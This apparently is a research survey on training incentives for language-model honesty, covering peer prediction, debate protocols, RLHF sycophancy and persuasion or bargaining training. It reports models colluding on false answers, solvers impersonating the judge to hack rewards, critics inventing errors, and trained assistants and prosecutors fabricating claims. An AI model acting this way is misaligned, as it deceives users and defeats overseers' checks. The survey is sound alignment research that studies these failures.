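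Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium when all participants hold the same prior beliefs. They infer that training on the scores will lead models towards honesty. But the proof considers deviations by only one model at a time, and they acknowledge that it does not cover collusion. The essay-length example suggests that several copies of a model could collude by settling on the same false answer for reasons that a weak expert cannot foresee. Each answer would then earn credit for predicting the others. The experiment did not test this joint learning, because the researchers chose the answer pairs from fixed scores before the final training began.

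Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, have several different language models judge whether another model's answers are correct, and pay each judge by comparison with the rest. They count how often two judges gave each combination of verdicts and calculate

$$D=n_{11}n_{00}-n_{10}n_{01},$$

where $n_{10}$, for instance, is the number of answers that only the first judge called correct. The payment is the product of $D$ for two separate batches of answers. A judge that always gives the same verdict makes $D$ zero and earns nothing.

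The judges adjust their policies over repeated rounds while the underlying models stay fixed. Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods and prove that the judges' policies converge to a truthful equilibrium. But the payment alone cannot produce this convergence. If one judge reverses all its verdicts, $D$ changes sign in both batches and the product stays the same, so a judge that always lies earns the same as one that is always honest.

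Chen and colleagues rule out the reversed verdicts by further assuming that each policy stays within a small neighbourhood of a reference policy, such as truthful reporting. They suggest starting from a model fine-tuned to follow that reference policy. The proof therefore supports using these payments to refine judges that are already close to honest, but it doesn't establish what the payments would do to judges that start far from honesty.

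## Training language models by debate

Under peer prediction, several models can raise their payments together by settling on the same false answer. Debate removes that shared interest because one model's gain is the other's loss. Two models argue in front of a judge, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this game in 2018 so that people could supervise models on questions too hard to judge directly.

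Suppose a model states the total of a ledger with 1,024 entries, and the judge has time to look up only one entry. The model must also state a total for each half, and its opponent chooses which half to dispute. They keep halving the disputed part, and after ten rounds the judge looks up the single entry that remains. If the first total was wrong, at least one of the half-totals is wrong too, so an opponent that can add will always reach a false entry. If the first total was right, the opponent gains nothing by disputing it. In equilibrium, the first model reports the true total and the opponent disputes only false ones.

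Irving and his co-authors proved that a judge with little time can settle much larger problems in this way if both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Real models have limited computing power, which a dishonest debater can exploit.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can break an easy question into hard subclaims. Both sides then know the argument contains a flaw, but neither can locate it.

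Suppose two models debate whether a very large number is prime, and the number is actually the product of two primes. Both models know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors. The dishonest model claims that the number is prime, divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges, and claims that no range contains one. Its opponent knows that one of these ten claims is false but can only guess which. The dishonest model then divides the range its opponent chose into ten again. After five rounds, there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that the opponent's chosen range contains the smaller factor, so the dishonest model wins almost every debate.

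*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes who has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to the prover's subclaims. In the example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. To gain on average, the prover must pick out a range where that estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover picks a range at random and calls the estimate too high, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, for an average of zero.

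The full game goes as follows.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The program running the debate draws "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise, and pays the prover a small amount if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover calls the latest estimate too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
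3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The program draws one combination from those probabilities and works out whether the original claim would then be true. If the prover called the earlier estimate too low, it receives this result (1 or 0) minus the estimate. If it called the estimate too high, it receives the reverse.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim to debate further, and the game returns to step 2.
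6. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Each stage has $\rho$ times the weight of the one before, where the designer chooses $\rho$, and the last stage has a weight of 1.

Suppose the question is whether a drug works, and it works if most of three studies are sound. All three are sound, so the drug works. With $\rho=2$ and a single split, the three stages have weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The table gives an honest prover's average payment against each of three estimators.

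| Estimates | First answer | Consistency check | Human judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% for the drug and for each study | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 30% for the drug, 100% for each study | 0.075 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.425 |
| 30% for the drug, 53% for each study | 0.075 | 0 | 0.467 | 0.542 |

The estimator loses least by being honest. If it understates the drug's chances and then tells the truth about the studies, it fails the consistency check. If it also misreports the studies to stay consistent, it loses more when a person examines one of them.

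### "Stability" as a property of arguments

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim's probability is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. This sense of stability has nothing to do with learning, and it does not mean that training returns to honesty after a disturbance.

The three studies are stable enough for $\rho=2$, because two of them must fail before the conclusion changes. A proof that needs all ten of its steps is much more fragile. Even if every step is correct, the estimator can give each a 10% chance of being false and arrange the combinations so that exactly one step is false in every combination. The conclusion then has a probability of zero, although each estimate is only 10 percentage points off. With $\rho=2$ and a single split, an honest prover gets 0.1 against this estimator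 and 0.25 against an honest estimator, so the estimator does better by being dishonest. Raising $\rho$ to 10 removes this advantage, but an honest prover then gets only 0.01 against an honest estimator, which weakens the training signal.

Completeness, the guarantee that an honest prover can win, requires stability. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is $\rho$-stable, the prover earns at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average against any estimator, where $d$ is the number of splits.

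Soundness, the guarantee against dishonest provers, does not require stability. For every prover, some estimator limits its average payment to

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{the prover's answer is correct})}{\rho^{d+1}}+\eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the estimator gets more computing power. When the only available arguments are fragile, the protocol therefore rejects some true answers but still does not reward false ones.

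Suppose the prover commits to its strategy first and each player is within $\alpha$ of its best possible payoff. Together, the two guarantees imply that if $\alpha$ is below $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and nearly all questions have stable arguments that the prover can answer throughout, the prover is wrong on less than a fraction $5\varepsilon$ of questions. For the theorem to guarantee an error rate below 5%, $\alpha$ must be under 0.0025 in the drug example and under about 0.0000024 with $\rho=4$ and five splits. A long debate therefore has to be extremely close to equilibrium for the theorem to apply.

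The theorem also assumes that the final human judgements are correct. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims per split. This term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that a good enough estimator exists. It constructs one through a long series of corrections that each require the true answers, so nobody could run the procedure. The way an earlier version of the paper defined stability caused an error in its main theorem, which three of the present co-authors found and corrected.

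### Who commits first

The prover must commit first because the estimator in the proof is tailored to a fixed prover. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses a strategy and a follower then gives the best reply. To approximate it in training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update.

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, studied the order of play in a simpler game, where a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a particular answer, whether or not it is true, and the verifier tries to decide correctly. They found that the game has desirable equilibria when the verifier commits first.

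The outcome can depend on which player commits to a strategy first. Suppose a prover wants a verifier to accept, for each number, the claim that it has a factor, which is true of 60% of the numbers. The verifier can divide but cannot search for factors. If the verifier commits first to accepting a claim only when the prover supplies a factor, the prover's best reply is to supply one whenever it exists, and the verifier is always right. If the prover commits first, it can refuse to supply any factors. The verifier then does best by accepting every claim, since most are true, so the prover wins every time instead of 60% of the time, and the verifier is wrong in 40% of cases.

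In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied the game to language models that solved grade-school maths problems, and kept the verifier as the leader. The prover received more reward for correct solutions in its helpful role and for wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. In both roles, solutions of the required kind received more reward if the verifier found them convincing. Over successive rounds of training, provers learned to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate. However, the verifier only had to resist sneaky provers from the same family of models, so its success does not show that it would resist provers from a stronger family.

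Training a model to be easy to check can make it less accurate. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one fixed model to solve the problem and training another to turn the solution into a checkable form without changing the answer.

### What a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the agent by debate, using the prover-estimator game or a better successor. The argument has four parts: training reaches an approximate equilibrium, the agent is mostly correct at that equilibrium, it stays mostly correct in use, and its remaining errors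 cannot add up to a disaster.

The theorem gives no error bound for models far from equilibrium, so training must converge. Debate is a zero-sum game like rock-paper-scissors, where learners can circle an equilibrium without reaching it. If rewards level off, that would suggest that neither model can easily improve by a small change. Buhl and colleagues also note that algorithms can find the equilibrium quickly in games small enough to list every strategy in a table. They call this weak evidence because a language model has far too many strategies to list.

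Exploration matters because two models can stop improving before either has tried its best strategy. If the critic never discovers an objection, training won't push the solver to remove the flaw that the objection would expose. A model might also deliberately avoid a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to show that exploration has been sufficient and call this a major gap in the argument. As a test, they suggest freezing the first model and continuing to train its opponent. If the first model's reward then falls substantially, the opponent had missed a better strategy.

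Even a well-trained agent may behave differently on tasks unlike those it saw in training. Under the sketch, the developer therefore keeps running debates during use and regularly retrains the agent on the results. This helps only if a few errors do little harm before the next update. If an agent takes 1,000 actions and at most 1% are bad, it cannot carry out sabotage that needs 50 bad actions, but it could still cause a disaster that needs only one. Buhl and colleagues describe how a developer could show that retraining is frequent enough, but offer no experiment showing that retraining keeps an agent honest.

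The sketch also depends on people judging the final claims without systematic errors, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be among the hardest parts to establish. They conclude that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques.

### Judges and critics before training

Debate can improve training only if it gives the judge useful information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured this without training any models. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and compared debate with a format in which only the solver argued. They scored the judge's verdicts with equal weight on right and wrong answers, and a critic raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers.

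In the other two pairings, the critic made no significant difference. It was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.

Human judges may use debates better than weaker AI models do (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). But people could not judge quickly enough for training, which requires very many judgements, some on long records of an agent's work.

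### Training a solver and a critic

An early training experiment was modestly encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, while training a single model to persuade the judge unopposed did not improve it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate also makes the answers themselves more accurate. A Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned to solve competition-style maths problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was a weaker model that solved about 67% of the problems and stayed fixed during training. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

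Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or another debater. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, a pattern known as reward hacking. With a critic, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when training used the correct answers. Preventing the later fall in accuracy matters more than the two-point difference in the peak, because developers who lack the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

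The critic was far from honest. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but it could earn more by inventing errors. When a correct solution would otherwise win all eight votes, the critic earns nothing by confirming it, but 0.25 by inventing an error that wins two votes. As training went on, the critic rarely conceded. Kenton and colleagues also told the solver to give wrong answers, but the rewards overrode this instruction, and training brought the solver back to nearly the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, because training can override a prompt more easily than a habit acquired in earlier training.

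In a post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the one-sided design on the grounds that developers would keep only the solver's first answer, so the critic may lie as long as its attacks make that answer more accurate. This is a weaker aim than an equilibrium in which both models are honest, and it fails if the judge believes the lies. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, the critic won almost every debate by making long objections, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, although they could also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error.

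Kenton and colleagues also mention a similar experiment by another group, in which solutions became more accurate even as the critic increasingly misled the judge with spurious objections. A solver can improve while training with a dishonest critic, but the critic's dishonesty makes the judge's verdicts an unreliable measure of whether training is working.

Kenton and colleagues tested whether training had settled by matching each version of the solver and critic against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The solver seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and the critic after about 25%, with no clear cycles. This is some evidence for the convergence that Buhl and colleagues require. But the matches compared versions only 5% of the training run apart, so they could miss a slow cycle. They also could not reveal strategies that neither model had tried.

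### Does the critic need to learn?

If a fixed critic works as well as one that learns, the benefit of debate does not depend on the two models reaching an equilibrium. The research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). As a substitute for training, they generated many solutions and critiques for each problem and favoured those that the judge scored highest.

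On programming problems, selecting solutions this way without a critic raised their scores but made them less accurate. An ordinary critic prevented this. Also selecting the most damaging critiques produced no clear further gain on programming, logic or formal mathematics. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, debate with a critic that did not learn did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

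A possible explanation is that a solver in training can gradually discover tricks that work on a fixed critic across many problems, while selection only chooses among solutions the model already produces. Arcadia Alignment also used 28 problems in the main experiment, too few to rule out a small benefit from a better critic.

### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

In all these experiments, the judge saw the whole exchange, and the debaters did not narrow a large claim down to one small step. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play the full prover-estimator game, using questions about long reading passages. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was usually negative or close to zero, and its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

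Guan and Hou conclude that equilibrium incentives do not reliably lead learners to the equilibrium. Their results do not fully support this, because the prover, which received at most 20 updates in the main experiment, hardly changed its behaviour from the original model's. The models barely learned the game, so they neither reached an honest equilibrium and then left it nor clearly settled on a dishonest one.

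The rewards also differed from those in the theorem. Guan and Hou trained the estimator directly on verdicts from a stronger model, which would not be available for questions that nobody can check. The debates were short, and none contained a deliberately hidden flaw, so the experiment did not test whether prover-estimator debate prevents obfuscated arguments.

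## Language models rewarded for pleasing or persuading people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to turn a language model into an assistant. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, while limiting how far it moves from its original behaviour. Unlike debate training, RLHF does not reward another model for finding fault with these answers.

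Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe where this training would end if it worked perfectly. If the original model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi_0(y)$, and the reward for that answer is $r(y)$, the trained model gives it with probability

$$\pi_\beta(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y')\,e^{\beta r(y')}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards reward. Suppose a user states a false belief and the original model agrees with it 20% of the time. If agreeing earns 1 more than correcting the user, the trained model agrees 65% of the time at $\beta=2$. If correcting earns 1 more, it agrees only 3% of the time.

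As $\beta$ rises, each answer's probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\pi_\beta(y)}{d\beta}=\pi_\beta(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-\bar r\bigr),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward. This is the replicator equation with $\beta$ in place of time. In most of the earlier games, a strategy's payoff depended on what others were doing. Here the rewards are fixed, so strong enough training leads to whichever available answer scores highest, and honesty is an equilibrium only if no dishonest answer scores higher.

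A model may therefore become less honest in training for two reasons. The reward may never have favoured honesty, and training followed the reward. Or the reward may have favoured honesty but training moved the model away from honesty anyway, and only this would be a case of an honest equilibrium that fails under learning.

### How often someone has to check

A small invented model shows when a reward favours honesty. Suppose a false claim earns $g$ more than the truth if nobody checks it, and $L$ less than the truth if somebody does. If the chance of a check is $p$, lying gains $(1-p)g-pL$ on average, so honesty is at least as good when

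$$p\ge\frac{g}{g+L}.$$

With $g=1$ and $L=4$, someone must check at least 20% of claims. If a check exposes only half of the false claims it is applied to, the minimum doubles to 40%.

Users may not keep checking that often. Suppose checking a claim lowers a user's payoff by 0.1 and catching a false one raises it by 2. Checking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of claims are false, so users of a perfectly honest model stop checking, and lying becomes profitable. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which 5% of claims are false and users check 20% of them, and under the replicator equation behaviour circles around it, as in the begging game. A harsher penalty doesn't reduce lying in this equilibrium. If $L$ rises to 8, users check only 11% of claims, and 5% are still false. Making checks easier would reduce lying, and so would a commitment to check at a fixed rate high enough to make lying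 unprofitable, like the teacher's spot checks of essays.

A reward model is a commitment of this kind, because it normally stays fixed while the language model trains against it. But if the raters it learned from rarely checked claims, it will rarely penalise false ones. A developer who repeatedly retrains on users' ratings also brings back the problem of users who relax their checking.

The learner must also experience the penalty. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), simulated merchants know from their instructions that sales depend on their star rating, but not that fabricated claims lower it. They can discover that link only by being penalized.

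### Ratings given before the outcome

A customer who rates a shopping assistant at the end of a chat hasn't yet seen whether the product does what the assistant promised. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used ratings of this kind to train assistants based on Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, small models that Meta released in 2023 and 2024. All the training ratings came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, which played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. The simulated customer wanted a particular feature, such as an 8K screen, and could learn about it only from the assistant, which saw a table describing three products.

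*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then measured how this training had affected the assistants' honesty. It used three versions of each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, in which the cheapest product had the feature, lacked it, or came with no information about it. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8b.

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After | Reported its status correctly, before training | After |
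|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% | 62.3% | 9.7% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% | 61.9% | 25.8% |

If the three cases are equally common, a customer who hears that the feature is present can be 73% confident of it before the assistant is trained but only 39% confident afterwards. A guess would be right 33% of the time, so the trained assistant was close to pooling.

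Liang and colleagues estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave in separate multiple-choice questions. These beliefs still tracked the facts, but their correlation with the assistant's claims fell by about 0.29.

Training also made true but misleading statements more common and more harmful. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the feature, up to 1, for the cheapest product that had it. These statements lowered the score by 0.49 before training and by 0.89 afterwards. A rater who checked only whether each statement was literally true would miss the misleading ones.

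The earlier *RLHS* experiment shows that the reward caused the problem. When Liang and colleagues repeated the training, the main change was that the rater saw a simulation of what happened after the purchase before choosing between conversations. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the customer's actual benefit fell below zero. With delayed ratings, both rose, and assistants became willing to say that no product had the feature. The simulation had to be independent of the sales talk, so that an assistant couldn't improve its rating by raising false hopes, but it didn't have to be perfectly accurate.

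This supports the explanation that the reward never favoured honesty. A rater who judges immediately never catches the false claim, so $p$ is zero and lying gets a higher reward than honesty for any positive $g$.

Ratings from real users suggest that the problem also occurs outside simulations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a higher share of thumbs-up to conversations that could distort their beliefs, values or actions than to conversations in general. When the distortion seemed to have actually happened, ratings were well below average if it affected value judgements or actions, but above average if it affected beliefs about reality. One likely reason is that people can regret something they did, whereas someone who still holds a false belief has no reason to complain. If so, asking for ratings only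 after the outcome would not correct every kind of dishonesty.

### Competing for customers, voters and likes

Advertisers and campaigners may train models on an audience's choices instead of on satisfaction. El and Zou (2025) did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Moloch's Bargain*. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, who chose between two messages at a time. El and Zou trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which did somewhat better on average, they also trained the models to predict the audience's comments.

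The table gives results for this second version. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how many messages contained misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained model | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
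| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The gains in persuasion carried over to people, at least in sales. Human participants preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the original model's in 520 of 925 choices.

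El and Zou's best-known figures make the trade-off look sharper than this. El and Zou report 6.3% more sales alongside 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation. Each pair combines results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3% in sales had 5.7% more misrepresentation, and the run with 22.3% more disinformation gained 2.4 percentage points in votes. The largest figure, a 188.6% rise in social media disinformation, did come from the same run as the 7.5-point gain in engagement reported with it, but it is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts.

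"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o flagged any number that did not appear in the source, whether or not it was false. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits, the models again became more persuasive. Sales misrepresentation and populist language still increased, but election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

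El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the product description, biography or article, but the increases still occurred. They did not run a version without this instruction, so the experiment can't show whether it slowed the increases.

The audience saw only the messages and had no source to compare them with, so the reward didn't favour honesty. But it didn't necessarily favour lying either. Llama became more popular on social media while inventing fewer figures, which would be surprising if invented figures reliably won likes. When a reward doesn't depend on truth, honesty is only tied for best, and any other habit that wins votes can make a model more or less honest as a side effect.

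### Newer models trained to persuade and bargain

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) directly measured which tactics a persuasion reward favours. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B acted as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence easier to identify. A larger Qwen model played a juror and reported its probability of voting to convict. The prosecutor's reward was essentially the rise in that probability over three rounds.

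For the smaller prosecutor, training increased the average rise from 49 to 86 percentage points when the juror started at 10%. Fabricated claims grew from about one per case to more than six.

Wei and colleagues then compared tactics across 8,800 exchanges, adjusting for the strength of each case and for the model and instructions that produced the argument. Misrepresentation, pressure on the juror to change their belief, and false information were among the tactics most strongly associated with conviction. Some honest tactics, such as logical argument, were also associated with success. These are correlations, but they suggest that the reward often favoured lying here, whereas El and Zou's results are compatible with a reward that favoured neither lying nor honesty. If honest and dishonest tactics both work, exploration could also matter, because training may settle on whichever the model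 finds first.

To start the models closer to honesty, Wei and colleagues gave them definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, and in some runs first trained them on examples that contained no unacceptable ones. The best combination initially reduced the number of dishonest or coercive tactics per case by 45% for the smaller model. Most of the benefit faded once training for persuasion began, although models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples stayed somewhat better than the others. The models used the forbidden tactics even though their written reasoning showed that they could identify them.

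These models moved away from honesty, whereas an honest attractor would have pulled them back. A penalty for each unacceptable tactic reversed this movement. When Wei and colleagues trained models to recognise fabricated evidence, the models became nearly perfect at recognising it but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. All three results suggest that the reward did not favour honesty.

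Bargaining gives a model a more obvious reason to conceal the truth, because a seller who admits they would accept \$1.20 invites an offer of \$1.20. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had models negotiate over groceries. A judge rated their honesty about their own price limits from 0 to 4, where 2 means withholding information without lying. Before any training on the task, every model, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored between 1.0 and 1.3 when it knew both sides' limits and the other side did not.

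Despite their dishonesty, the informed players usually received less than half of the available gain, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. Training Qwen3-8B for profit made it a tougher negotiator and lowered its honesty score by 0.35 as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller. When buyer and seller trained together, prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed, which reduced the players' combined gain.

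This reward did not favour honesty either, but it's less clear that lying earned the extra profit. In one example from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the trained model's messages were nearly identical to the original's, and only its price offers had become more aggressive.

Reinforcement learning does not always measurably change a model's behaviour. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), 50 steps had no clear effect. Wei and colleagues used 100 steps on models with up to 14 billion parameters. None of these experiments trained a leading commercial model.

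### When the reward favours the truth

*The Polite Liar* (2025) blames the reward in the most sweeping terms, describing RLHF as producing "a reward landscape where truth carries no gradient". If that were generally true, RLHF could never make a model more honest.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a language model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers earned a higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, and the correcting answers did on most of the others.

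They then generated several ordinary answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers imitates stronger training. It made agreement more common where the reward favoured agreement and rarer where the reward favoured correction. This test therefore gives no sign that learning moves away from honesty when the reward supports it.

The tilt towards agreement seems to begin with the raters. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. But a slight majority for agreement isn't enough to tilt the reward. Suppose raters compare agreement equally often with each of ten corrections, nine ordinary and one excellent. If they prefer agreement to each ordinary correction 60% of the time, but prefer the excellent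 correction to agreement 99% of the time, they choose agreement in 54% of all comparisons. The average correction still earns a higher reward than agreement, because fitting the 99% preference requires a very high score for the excellent correction.

A dispute over an earlier experiment shows that results depend heavily on what raters can see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, presented at a 2025 conference, reported that RLHF made models better at convincing people of their answers without making the answers more accurate. One task involved questions about long stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the story, and that the language model saw an extract too short to determine the answer to 86% to 88% of the questions.

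When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, the model did little better than guessing, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The original team's first author replied that people judging such answers may not have the full text either. Chandna and colleagues responded that the judges in the earlier work had other help. Their replication covered only one of the original settings, without its human participants.

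Both sets of results fit the checking model, because raters reward whatever sounds convincing unless they can see the evidence, in which case they reward correct answers. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' approval has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but doubt that training on paid annotators' judgements has the same effect. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

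Shapira and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than its predecessor, even though the reward models they tested favoured correction on most questions. They did not break this comparison down by question, so the increase may have come entirely from questions where the reward favoured agreement, but it could also have come from rare answers with very high scores.

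Suppose every correction earns 1, while 99% of agreeing answers earn nothing and the remaining 1% earn 5. Corrections earn far more on average. If the original model agrees 20% of the time, moderate training at $\beta=1$ lowers this to 19%, but stronger training at $\beta=2$ raises it to 88%, because it heavily favors the few agreeing answers that score 5. The reward would therefore look safe early in training. This is still a fault in the reward, because the highest-scoring answers were always agreeing ones.

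The formula treats each question separately, but a real network uses the same parameters for all of them, so what it learns from one task can change its behaviour in another. After training only as prosecutors, Wei and colleagues' models also fabricated more when they played house sellers and nutritionists. The shopping assistants trained on immediate ratings did worse on general tests of truthfulness. The models became less honest in these other settings even though no reward there had favoured lying. Neither experiment tested whether rewarding honesty in those settings would have prevented this.

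## Training that moves language models back towards honesty

Wei and colleagues' prosecutors became more honest again once each unacceptable tactic carried a penalty. Developers can also train a model to imitate honest examples, or train it on explanations of why honesty matters. A changed reward favours honesty for as long as training uses it. After training on examples or explanations, whether the model stays honest depends on the rewards in later training.

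### Rewards for leaving a listener better informed

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had one language model play a seller who wanted a buyer to come to a house showing, and another play a trusting buyer. They changed the reward to depend on what the buyer came to believe, because a seller can mislead without saying anything false.

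Let $\phi$ list the house's features, with 1 for each one it has and 0 for each one it lacks. Let $b_0$ and $b_n$ be the buyer's beliefs before and after the seller's $n$ messages. Belief misalignment is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\|\phi-b_n\|_1-\|\phi-b_0\|_1\Bigr),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the errors over all features. Suppose the house has no garage and the buyer starts out 50% sure that it has one. A message that makes the buyer 90% sure scores 0.4, and one that makes the buyer 10% sure scores −0.4. Silence scores zero, so a seller who minimises the measure does better by disclosing the truth than by withholding it.

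Across 60 dialogues, this measure had a correlation of 0.79 with people's ratings of how deceptive the speaker was. Four other measures, including a count of deceptive statements, had correlations between 0.58 and 0.74.

Abdulhai and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in several ways, using the training algorithms KTO and PPO for the runs with rewards. The table shows belief misalignment rescaled from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.11 doesn't mean 11% of statements were false.

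| Model or training | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Reward for task success only (KTO) | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Reward for success and against deception (KTO) | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| Reward against deception (PPO) | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The reported 77.6% reduction compares the last row with the instruction-tuned version. Compared with the original model, the reduction is about 74%. The seller's task reward fell by about a quarter, but it fell just as far in the run that rewarded only task success, so honesty was not clearly the cause.

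Instructions alone were less reliable. On the same task, asking Gemma 2 27B to be truthful lowered its score from 0.48 to 0.33, while a similar request raised Llama-3.1-70B's from 0.67 to 0.75.

The trained seller was tested in new conversations, but not on a new task or with a more suspicious buyer, so the experiment does not show whether its honesty would carry over to either. Using this reward also requires the developer to know the true features of the house.

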